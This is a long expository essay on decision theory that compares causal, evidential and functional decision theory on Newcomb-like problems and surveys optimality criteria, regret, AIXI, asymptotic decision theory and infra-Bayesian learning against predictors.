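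An agent who follows CDT has trouble reaching a decision. If she expects to stay, she expects Death to be in Damascus, and since she treats his location as independent of her choice, she prefers Aleppo. Once she expects to go to Aleppo, she prefers Damascus. James Joyce has defended one way out, in which she settles on probabilities that make her indifferent. Let p be her probability of staying, and so also her probability that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth p × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which are equal when p = 0.5005. If she then picks a city at random with those probabilities, by a method that Death can predict, she dies wherever she goes and spends an average of $499.50 on fleeing.

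The loss is much larger if someone offers her, for $1, a coin whose fall even Death can't predict. Choosing a city by tossing it would give her a real 50% chance of survival. An EDT or FDT agent buys the coin, for an expected payoff of $500,000 − $500 − $1 = $499,499. A CDT agent declines because the coin seems to add nothing. She believes that Death will find her, but she calculates her payoff as if his location were independent of her choice, so her calculation already includes about a 50% chance of escape without the coin.

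The table below gives average payoffs, calculated from before the agent receives a message or sees inside a box. One row covers a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to take only that box when it is visibly full. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because she learns nothing more about it from her choice.

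| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% predictor | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Transparent boxes, 99% predictor | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Evidential blackmail | −$100.2m | −$0.6m | −$0.6m |
| Mechanical blackmail, perfect predictor | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Death in Damascus | $0 | −$499.50 | $0 |
| Death in Damascus with a $1 coin | $499,499 | −$499.50 | $499,499 |

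FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every row, but this result depends on how the payoffs are averaged. Among agents who receive the message in evidential blackmail, those who pay lose $100 million and those who refuse lose $150 million, so EDT does better than FDT when only those agents are counted.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they aren't rich. Spelled out, the argument behind the question is:

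1. The followers of one theory predictably end up richer than the followers of another.
2. Both groups faced the same problem.
3. If two groups face the same problem and one of them predictably ends up richer, that group's theory is the better guide to choice.
4. So the theory whose followers end up richer is better.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise for Newcomb's problem. Even a fierce critic of FDT, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, grants that one-boxers are better off on average, though he denies that this shows what it is rational to do. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, takes the opposite view. Topper argues that since all the theories are attempts to maximise expected utility, we should use whichever does so most effectively, which is close to the third premise.

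In 1978, Gibbard and Harper replied that a predictor can make irrational people rich by rewarding irrationality, which is an objection to the third premise. David Lewis replied similarly in 1981 that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million for them to take by the time they chose.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this reply works only against theories we have other reasons to distrust. The alphabetical rule does badly on almost every problem, so if it wins a prize on one, we can attribute that to an odd problem. EDT does badly in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes a taste for smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent who follows EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so she gives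 up $1,000 without lowering her risk of cancer. An agent who follows FDT smokes, and also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Saying that Newcomb's problem rewards FDT's irrationality therefore assumes the point in dispute.

Gibbard and Harper argued that nobody can consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In each, something the agent can't now affect settles whether she gets the million, and she then chooses whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a CDT agent would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the predictor makes a prediction. But she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, even before the cancer develops, because that would not improve her chances of avoiding it. So the two problems differ even by CDT's standards. A causal decision theorist can agree, and add that committing early causes the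 box to be full, while taking one box later does not.

The smoking lesion also raises doubts about using average wealth as the test. People who refrain from smoking are less likely to have the lesion, so on average they live longer than smokers, but few philosophers would conclude that refraining is wise. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problem as usually described gives EDT agents false beliefs. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They regard the problem as badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

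Joyce (1999) objects to the second premise. A typical one-boxer faces a full box B and chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a typical two-boxer faces an empty one and chooses between $0 and $1,000. The two-boxer ends up poorer, but she can envy the one-boxer's options without envying her choice, because the two-boxer took the better of her two options and the one-boxer didn't.

Whether the two agents faced the same problem depends on whether the problem's description includes the contents of the box. A defender of FDT would say that the description leaves them out, since both agents had the same chance to be someone for whom the predictor fills the box. Joyce's comparison holds the contents fixed while the choice varies, so it assumes CDT's way of comparing options, as the appeal to dominance does.

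Ian Wells tried to turn the argument against EDT in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (*Mind*, 2019). He accepted that one-boxers and two-boxers have unequal opportunities, and described a new problem in which he thought the opportunities were equal and EDT's followers still predictably ended up poorer than CDT's. Arif Ahmed replied in the same journal in 2020 that Wells had not described such a problem, and that EDT's followers do at least as well under each way of filling in the details that Ahmed considered. The dispute had by then shifted from who earns more in the old cases to whether anyone could construct a case with equal opportunities.

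Death in Damascus is awkward for Joyce's defence. Whether the agent goes to Damascus or Aleppo, she finds Death there, and with his location held fixed, she would have done better in the other city. So no agent makes the best of her situation, whatever theory she follows. Gibbard and Harper accepted that any choice here will turn out to have been the wrong one.

### Losing money voluntarily

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose testing a theory by asking whether its followers will hand money to someone else when they could walk away and lose nothing. This test doesn't require us to compare the wealth of two groups. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they don't expect any theory to earn the most in every problem.

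In the Adversarial Offer scenario, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows this. Whichever box the buyer picks has a 25% chance of containing $3, so buying it has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and EDT and FDT agents buy neither.

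A CDT agent always buys. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted she would take box 1 or box 2, and let p₀ be her probability that the seller predicted neither. These add up to 1. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing money. Because CDT holds the prediction fixed, she calculates that buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

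As soon as she has chosen, she updates on her choice and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. She can't say she made the best of a bad situation, because declining would have cost her nothing, and the box she left behind probably contains $3.

The loss in this version is only an average, and the two sides disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT agent can't commit to walking away on Tuesday, and she knows she will buy a box. On Monday she values that purchase as an outsider would, at −$0.25, so she pays the $0.20. Someone who refused both offers would have lost nothing.

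The seller only has to predict better than random guessing, which is right half the time, so this can work even if, as defenders of CDT might say, nobody can predict them very well. If her accuracy is 1/2 + ε, she can profit by offering any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 51% accuracy, the range is $2.00 to about $2.04. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds against human players.

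A buyer with a coin that the seller can't predict could profit by choosing a box at random. The paper responds by supposing that the seller can see whether the buyer is randomising and empties both boxes if so. Randomising then loses money by CDT's own reckoning, so the agent goes back to picking a box without it. The paper takes more seriously a repair in which the agent has several probability distributions and judges each option by the worst of them. Under this version of CDT, she buys neither box, because at least one distribution makes each box probably empty, but she still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

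Adversarial Offer is good evidence against standard CDT, but it doesn't help much in ranking the other theories, since even a rule that refuses every offer would pass. EDT passes too, but it does badly in evidential blackmail, where a competent researcher can collect $100 million from it nearly every time. Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves list XOR blackmail among the cases in which an EDT agent would want to commit in advance to a choice she will later not want to make.

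### Schwarz on how to measure success

Schwarz refereed the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and later posted his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He calls FDT's advice in the blackmail cases "insane". Suppose a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows she will never face anything like this again. He says she should pay, and that it is irrelevant that people who refuse receive fewer demands. He admits that this is only a judgement about a case, which neither side can prove from neutral premises.

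Schwarz also argues, more generally, that FDT's record depends on which cases we count. Among people facing a blackmailer's demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Among people looking at a full transparent box, those who take both boxes end up $1,000 ahead. FDT comes out ahead only if we also count the demands that never arrived and the boxes that would have been empty. Schwarz accepts that counting these can make sense, at least when they result from the agent's own dispositions. He compares this to asking which rule an engineer should build into an agent who must earn as much as possible over a lifetime. But the best rule depends on the environment, and FDT would be a poor choice in one that penalized agents for following it.

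The engineer could also build a CDT agent with different desires. In Schwarz's example, a prisoner named Twinky faces a prisoner's dilemma with her clone. If she follows CDT and cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she stays silent. Similarly, a blackmail victim who follows CDT and is too proud to give in will refuse, and a blackmailer who can predict this leaves him alone. This option somewhat weakens the practical case for FDT. It doesn't settle which rule does best for an agent whose desires are already fixed, and the claim about fair problems depends on that comparison.

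Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT does worse by any reasonable measure. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure a child would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so by FDT he should have one. A CDT agent in his place stays childless and has a better life.

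This comparison keeps the father an FDT agent while the son's theory changes. The CDT son benefits from a choice his father would not have made under CDT. If the father's theory changes along with the son's, CDT fathers have no children, so there is no son to be better off. The problem description doesn't specify which comparison is right.

When a reader objected in January 2019 that some of these situations could never arise with perfect predictors, Schwarz replied that he had meant reliable but fallible ones. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better as a population. But he thought a somewhat better test was to look at results across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and on that test selfish CDT agents usually win. He said he couldn't prove that his test was better.

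Schwarz objects similarly to the condition that a fair problem's outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. An evidential decision theorist can read "depends" as correlation, and on that reading EDT will often do better. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem fails the condition, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz accepts that FDT does better in many fair problems on one reading, but he thinks someone would choose that reading only to favour FDT. Extensionality partly meets this objection, because its definition doesn't mention any theory and Newcomb's problem satisfies it. But it concerns which problems to include, so it doesn't resolve his complaint about how to score them.

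### The exchange of 2026

The argument resumed in the summer of 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued at length against FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The post was online by 30 June and also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many of FDT's defenders write. A reply, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, was online by 6 July.

Bentham's Bulldog objects that FDT has no worked-out account of its hypotheticals, and also relies on a case from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but the agent burns to death if it contains a bomb. A predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and she errs about once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see that the bomb is in Left.

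Under FDT, she should take Left. Someone disposed to take Left meets a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases, while someone disposed to take Right nearly always loses $100, so Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. The same calculation favored refusing in mechanical blackmail. Bentham's Bulldog objects that the agent now knows for certain that taking Left will kill her and gain her nothing. He thinks a decision theory should address what it is rational to do now, not which dispositions are good to have or how to program a machine.

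Bentham's Bulldog also rejects the claim that FDT earns more. Defenders of FDT can say that its followers do best in whatever depends on their decision algorithm, but defenders of CDT can say that its followers do best in what they cause, and defenders of EDT can say the same about what their followers' acts indicate. As a direct counterexample, he uses a problem that Schwarz called Newcomb's Revenge in 2022, where a predictor gives a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He calls this unfair, but says that Newcomb's problem is unfair in exactly the same way. However, the 2017 definition of fairness excludes prizes for choices in a different dilemma but admits Newcomb's problem.

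*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends the restriction to fair problems by spelling out what it requires. Predictors may simulate the agent's choices but may not respond to her decision theory. The agent must also know the whole set-up, including which simulations of her someone might run. An FDT agent who knows a predictor may be simulating her for Newcomb's Revenge takes both boxes in the simulation and in reality, and leaves with $1,001,000. She loses only if the simulated agent wrongly believes it is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

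If the rules allow such deception, every theory can lose. The post pairs Newcomb's Revenge with a mirror image called Newcomb's Apology, in which the million goes to those who would take one box in Newcomb's problem. With deception, CDT earns $1,001,000 in the Revenge and $1,000 in the Apology, and FDT earns the reverse. Similarly, a prize for following FDT mirrors a prize for following CDT. If each problem has the same weight as its mirror image, the differences in payoff cancel out. FDT's total then exceeds CDT's by $999,000 × w, where w is the weight on the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

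The argument depends on weighting the paired problems equally, and its only basis for doing so is that they have the same structure. The world might still contain more of one kind than the other. But the ordinary Newcomb's problem has no mirror image that would cancel it in this way. Suppose a predictor fills box B only for people she expects to take both boxes in the problem they are facing. FDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, and each agent gets $1,001,000. Because FDT's recommendation changes with the predictor's rule, reversing the rule does not reverse the ranking.

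A commenter on the post doubted that CDT and FDT disagree under its rules. An agent who can't tell whether she is real or a simulation can reason causally that, if she is the simulation, taking one box will cause the real box to be full. Suppose she gives probability s to being the simulation and cares only about what the real agent receives. Then under CDT she should take one box whenever s × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − s) × $1,000, which means any s above 1/1001. So the theories disagree in Newcomb's problem only if the agent is almost sure that she is real. Bentham's Bulldog claims to be that sure, arguing that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. One reply was that a simulation would be a poor guide to his behaviour if it differed from him in a way he could notice and act on.

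Another reader asked why a simulated agent should know so much about the set-up. The post's author answered with an example in which an FDT agent thinks she might be in either of two problems and cares equally about both. In Mini Newcomb, the sure prize is $1 and the predicted prize is $1,000. In Bloody Revenge, the prizes are $1 million and $1 billion, and the billion goes to agents who would take both boxes in Mini Newcomb. The agent will take both boxes in Mini Newcomb, because the possible billion far outweighs the $999 she would gain by taking one. The author concluded that a decision theory gives no definite answer to Mini Newcomb until someone specifies which problems are in play and how much each counts. By the same reasoning, the payoffs in a table like the one above hold only if the agent is certain which row she is in.

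## What it could mean for a decision theory to be optimal

A table of payoffs is enough to show which decision theory is best only if one theory does at least as well as the others in every row. Otherwise somebody has to decide how to combine the rows, and the winner can depend on the method they choose.

Let V(T, P) be the average payoff that theory T earns on problem P, and let C be a class of problems. When Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some theory may match or outperform all rivals on fair problems, they are suggesting that it is pointwise optimal on that class:

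V(T, P) ≥ V(T′, P) for every problem P in C and every rival T′

A theory fails this standard if it loses to even one rival on even one problem, however small the loss and however unusual the problem. The advantage of the standard is that nobody has to decide which problems matter most.

Pareto optimality is a much weaker requirement. T is Pareto optimal on C if there is no rival T′ with

V(T′, P) ≥ V(T, P) for every P in C, and V(T′, P) > V(T, P) for at least one

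So a theory can lose on nearly every problem and still be Pareto optimal, provided that it beats each of its rivals somewhere.

To compare averages, we give each problem a weight w(P), such as the probability of meeting it, and look for the theory with the highest value of

Σ w(P) · V(T, P)

A pointwise optimal theory has the highest weighted average whatever the weights are. A theory that has the highest average when every weight is positive must be Pareto optimal, because a rival that did better on some problems and worse on none would have a higher average.

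Regret is the gap between what a theory earned and what the best rival would have earned:

Reg(T, P) = max V(T′, P) − V(T, P), with the maximum over all rivals T′

A cautious designer might choose the theory whose largest regret is smallest. Pointwise optimality requires zero regret on every problem.

Finally, suppose the problems arrive in an endless sequence P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. T is optimal in the limit if, for every rival T′,

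lim inf (1/n) · Σ [V(T, Pₜ) − V(T′, Pₜ)] ≥ 0 as n grows, with the sum running from t = 1 to n

This means that no rival keeps a lasting lead in average payoff. Any finite run of losses, however bad, makes no difference.

Here are three imaginary theories with made-up payoffs.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Average, equal weights | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6.00 | 6 |
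| Theory B | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5.67 | 4 |
| Theory C | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.33 | 9 |

None of A, B and C is pointwise optimal, but all three are Pareto optimal. A has the best average if the problems count equally, while B has the smallest worst-case regret. If problems 1 and 2 each come up once and problem 3 then repeats forever, only C is optimal in the limit.

The average also depends on the weights. With weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, B leads with 5.25, ahead of C with 4.75 and A with 4.50. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, C leads with 5.5. Anyone can therefore make a preferred theory win by choosing the weights.

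Other standards, which don't combine payoffs in any of these ways, include never taking a loss that one could have avoided by walking away, matching a rival once told what the rival does, and being optimal relative to some added axioms.

### Agents that don't know their environment

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards, have worked out what several of these standards amount to over very large classes. Their agents don't initially know which environment they are in. A policy here maps each history of actions, observations and rewards to the next action.

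The best-known ideal agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It gives positive weight to every computable environment and maximises its expected reward under those weights. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that repeats the same action forever.

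To prove this, suppose some rival did at least as well as policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history h. Consider an environment that first produces the observations and rewards in h. If the next action is the one π would take, the reward is 1 forever after, and otherwise it is 0 forever after. In this environment π does better than the rival, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment", and every policy has one in which it does better than any given rival. A program for such an environment needs to store only a finite history and a single action, so the environment is computable even if π is not.

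Restricting the class to fair problems would not avoid the theorem's result, because a buddy environment responds only to actions. The agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in matters more. The FDT claim is about decision theories that are first given a description of the problem, and any sensible theory given the description of a buddy environment would take the rewarded action. So the theorem does not make Pareto optimality trivial for known problems. It becomes trivial there too if the class includes, for each theory, a problem that rewards following that theory.

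Average payoff is little better as a criterion in this setting. AIXI has the highest possible average under its own weights by definition, but Leike and Hutter show that it can do almost as badly as possible under others. For example, an environment could give a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and a reward of 1 forever if it starts with any other. If this environment has a weight of 1 − ε, AIXI's average is at most ε, while a policy that starts differently gets at least 1 − ε. Conversely, for any computable policy, even "do nothing", there are weights under which its average is within ε of the best possible.

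An agent with bad weights may also never discover that they are bad. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior", which gives a large weight to an environment that punishes any departure from some policy π with zero reward forever. As long as the agent expects π to earn more than a small threshold, it never departs from π and so never learns whether the punishment is real.

One response is to allow only natural weights. The usual weights favour environments that a short program can produce, but a program's length depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter discuss requiring a language that is easy to translate to and from some reference language, but object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference language. An earlier attempt by Markus Müller to identify natural programming languages mathematically failed. Under Wei Dai's standard, the weights could at least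 depend on evidence about which problems are common.

Leike and Hutter consider whether, in the limit, an agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current position. No policy achieves this in every computable environment. Some policies achieve a weaker version, which requires only that the average gap over time go to zero, but AIXI fails even that. They doubt that it is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap with low rewards and no exit. Once the agent is inside, nothing it could do would be better.

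### Regret when the environment reacts

In a sequence of problems, regret depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the agent acting differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, consider a player who chooses an action Xₜ in each of T rounds and suffers a loss fₜ, which may depend on all her actions so far. Ordinary regret compares her total loss with that of a fixed action y as follows:

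max over y of E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

In the second term, the adversary (whoever sets the losses) still reacts to the actions she really took, while she somehow plays y unnoticed. Policy regret instead uses the loss she would have suffered if she had played y all along:

E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

The two are equal if the losses in each round depend only on that round's action, but they differ in a repeated Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds. Box B is full in the first round, and after that the predictor fills it only if the agent took one box in the previous round.

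| | Total winnings | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $100,000,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Always take both boxes | $1,100,000 | $0 | $98,900,000 |

The one-boxer has ordinary regret because the boxes were already full each time, and taking both would have gained her another $1,000. The two-boxer has none, because she always took the better option given what was in the boxes. Ordinary regret makes the same comparison as CDT does in a single round, while policy regret is closer to UDT's comparison of whole policies. The payoff table for theories A, B and C has only enough information to calculate policy regret, because it doesn't show what one theory would earn against the environment's reaction to another.

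Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can keep its ordinary regret low, even if it does badly, by provoking the adversary into making every action equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the converse question of whether low policy regret guarantees low ordinary regret. It doesn't for the one-boxer above, whose ordinary regret grows by $1,000 a round while her policy regret stays at zero.

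No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, y is an action that the learner takes in the first round with some probability p > 0. The adversary assigns no loss in that round. In every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 if the learner started with y and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is p × (T − 1), but it would have lost nothing by always playing a different action. Policy regret therefore grows in proportion to T, while ordinary regret is zero. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends the argument to games with changing states, using an adversary that reacts only to the policy the learner followed in the first episode.

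This adversary is fair in that it responds only to actions. Like a buddy environment, it defeats the learner because the learner doesn't find out the rules in time. An agent who knew them would avoid y. The result therefore rules out a learning algorithm that does well in every such environment, but not a decision theory that does well on every such problem when given its description.

Low policy regret is possible if the adversary's memory is limited to the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary learning algorithm and make it repeat each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. At the end of the batch, the algorithm receives only the average loss. In the first m rounds of each batch, the adversary may still be reacting to the previous action, but after that it is reacting to the current one, as it would have if the learner had played that action all along. If the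 original algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the new one's policy regret is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + T · m/τ + τ

The middle term accounts for losses in the rounds when the adversary is still adjusting. If R(J) = √J, m = 1, and the learner plays a million rounds in batches of 100, the bound is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, or about 2% of the largest possible loss. In the repeated Newcomb's problem, a learner who plays in batches sees the box fill up during a batch of one-boxing and can discover that one-boxing earns more.

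*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) places the same kind of limit on opponents who respond to whole policies. The opponent's policy is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies, so a learner who keeps the same policy for m episodes faces a stable response to it. The learner's benchmark is the best policy when each policy is evaluated against the response it would produce.

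An opponent may also adapt to make a profit. In *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025), an agent with private information commits to a learning algorithm, and the other party then chooses whatever earns the most revenue against it. The paper argues that such an agent may deliberately avoid algorithms with low ordinary regret, so low ordinary regret isn't a neutral measure of competence against this kind of opponent.

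### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), from late 2016, aimed for optimality in the limit for agents that predictors reason about. It uses a logical inductor to estimate payoffs that are too hard to calculate. Its hypotheses about the world are functions called embedders, which take an agent as input and return a payoff, much as an environment program does.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* divides the theory into two algorithms. The first starts with a known embedder and a finite list of strategies, estimates what each strategy would earn if plugged into the embedder, and copies the best. The second chooses the embedder. It keeps embedders that give the right payoff when ADT itself is plugged in, a test called the reality filter, and picks the one with the highest predicted payoff. If that prediction is wrong, the embedder should eventually fail the filter.

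ADT's main success is on the problem Agent Simulates Predictor. In each round, an agent gets $1,000 if it takes action 2. Whichever action it takes, it also gets $1,000,000 times the probability that a weaker predictor gave to action 1. An agent that learns from occasional experiments finds that action 2 always pays $1,000 more, because the predictor can't foresee the experiments. It gradually shifts to action 2 and ends up with about $1,000 a round. An ADT agent finds that an agent that always takes action 1 would earn $1,000,000 a round, so it copies that agent.

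ADT's fairness condition is a version of extensionality for long sequences. If the difference between two agents' actions tends to zero, the difference between their payoffs must too. The original optimality theorem also required every strategy on the list to settle on fixed probabilities, and payoffs to settle when the strategy did. Even a game of predicting a sequence of bits did not meet these conditions. The theorem's conclusion was that, on problems that did meet them, the copying algorithm would do at least as well in the long run as every strategy on its list.

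The proof wrongly assumes that a mixture of equally good strategies must be as good as each of them, an error that one of ADT's inventors has accepted. A counterexample is a game that pays 1 if two players make the same move and 0 if they don't, where the other player always uses the same probabilities as the agent. "Always left" and "always right" each earn 1, so the algorithm mixes them evenly and earns only 0.5 on average. A later version without mixed actions avoids this error but loses on problems that punish whatever the theory chooses.

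ADT also has trouble playing against itself in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* argues that both will go straight and crash. Each adopts an embedder in which the other driver sees her strategy and adapts to it, so each expects the other to give way. But an ADT agent who always goes straight acts like a simple program that always goes straight, so the fairness condition requires them to earn the same. An embedder in which the simple program wins and ADT crashes breaks that condition, so the paper's argument works only if ADT may consider unfair embedders.

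Chicken causes trouble even without that embedder. Suppose going straight has a payoff of 1 if the other driver swerves and 0 if she doesn't, while swerving always has a payoff of 0.8. In the "copy" embedder, the other driver uses the same probabilities as the agent, and the best plan is to swerve 90% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the "delusion" embedder, the other driver is an ADT agent whose behaviour stays the same whatever strategy we plug in for the first agent. If ADT agents swerve 90% of the time, going straight has an expected payoff of 0.9 in this embedder, so the agent switches to it. The other driver runs the same program and switches too, and they crash. Both embedders pass the reality filter because both give the correct result when ADT plays ADT. In one stable pattern, the agents use the copy embedder in 90% of rounds and crash in the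 other 10%, for an average payoff of 0.729.

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) traces this loss to a gap between two estimates of an action's payoff. The first is the embedder's estimate when the agent plugs that action in. The second is what the agent should expect given that she really chooses the action, which accounts for the other driver probably choosing it too. The post adds a filter that rejects an embedder if the two estimates differ and the agent has a real chance of using that embedder. The post then proves that total regret, relative to the best strategy for the true embedder, grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

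This guarantees optimality in the limit only if the true embedder is on a finite list and passes both filters, and the inductor's payoff estimates become accurate on average. The post doesn't extend the proof to a list that grows over time. Its author thinks the largest obstacle is guaranteeing that the true embedder passes the reality filter.

### Learning against a predictor of policies

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not to its policy. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that when this assumption fails, agents that learn a value for each action and prefer the action with the highest value can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if its actions still look best in the environment that the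 policy itself brings about. The optimal policy may not be ratifiable, as with staying put in Death in Damascus.

An infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs are sets of probability distributions, or generalisations of them, and it judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* defines a Newcombian problem as a function ν together with a loss for each outcome. Given a policy and the observations so far, ν returns probabilities for the next observation. A policy π is optimal if it minimises the expected loss when ν responds to π. All these problems are fair in the sense that payoffs depend only on choices and policies.

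The agent represents such a problem by treating the predicted policy as an unknown fact about the world, without assigning probabilities to the possible predictions. A branch where the agent acts differently from the prediction counts as a logical contradiction in the model and contributes no loss. Since the agent judges each policy by its worst-case loss, such a branch can't make a policy look worse. In Newcomb's problem, with losses of 0 for getting the million and 1 for getting the thousand, the worst-case loss is 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing.

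The infra-Bayesian agent also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. With a 1% risk of termites, damage of $1,000,000 and a demand for $1,000, paying has an expected loss of 0.01099 and refusing has an expected loss of 0.01, where the damage counts as a loss of 1. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Agents using CDT, EDT or ADT refuse to pay. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, because on a scale from 0 for winning $10,000 to 1 for losing $100, a payer's expected loss is 0.5 and a refuser's is about 0.99.

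The general theorem behind these examples applies to repeated problems that are pseudocausal, which roughly means that the outcome can't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero under its policy. As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, the lowest loss it can expect under its model approaches the lowest loss any policy could achieve in the real problem, and policies that are nearly optimal in the model become nearly optimal in the real problem. So a learner with low regret that has this model among its hypotheses must end up behaving almost optimally.

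The version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor is not pseudocausal. Someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it, yet box B is empty because of that disposition. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, two-boxers occasionally see the million, and the theorem applies. But the rarer the mistakes, the more repetitions the agent may need.

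The theorem shows how a low-regret learner would behave but doesn't explain how to build one. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) supplies part of the missing theory for learners whose hypotheses give a set of possible distributions for each action. Its bounds depend on how much a learner can still lose if its data barely distinguish the true hypothesis from its current estimate. They apply to uncertain environments in general and aren't specific to predictors. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a working agent for Newcomb-like problems, but only for those with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over between rounds.

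## Fair problems built to defeat a given theory

A theory is not pointwise optimal if it loses to even one rival on one fair problem. To show that no theory is pointwise optimal on fair problems, we can therefore find a recipe that turns any theory into a fair problem on which it loses. The usual recipe is to build a problem whose payoffs are set by computing what the theory recommends in that same problem and assigning a higher payoff to doing something else. Logicians call this kind of construction diagonal, so the result is a diagonal problem for the theory it defeats.

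### A simulated agent in Newcomb's problem

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 LessWrong post by the user drnickbone, describes two such problems for timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. In the first, a predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this problem. She puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes one box, and leaves it empty otherwise. Box A holds $1,000 as usual. The predictor explains all this to the player, who then chooses.

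A TDT agent reasons that the simulated agent will choose as she does, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Anyone else can work out that the simulated agent took one box and that box B is full, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If box A held nearly a million, the CDT agent would earn almost twice as much as the TDT agent. An FDT agent reasons as the TDT agent does and earns the same.

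drnickbone contrasts this with a plainly unfair problem, in which the predictor empties box B if she detects that the player is running TDT. Two players who take the same boxes then get different amounts. In the simulation problem they get the same amount, because the predictor fills the boxes without looking at the player at all. The problem is therefore extensional.

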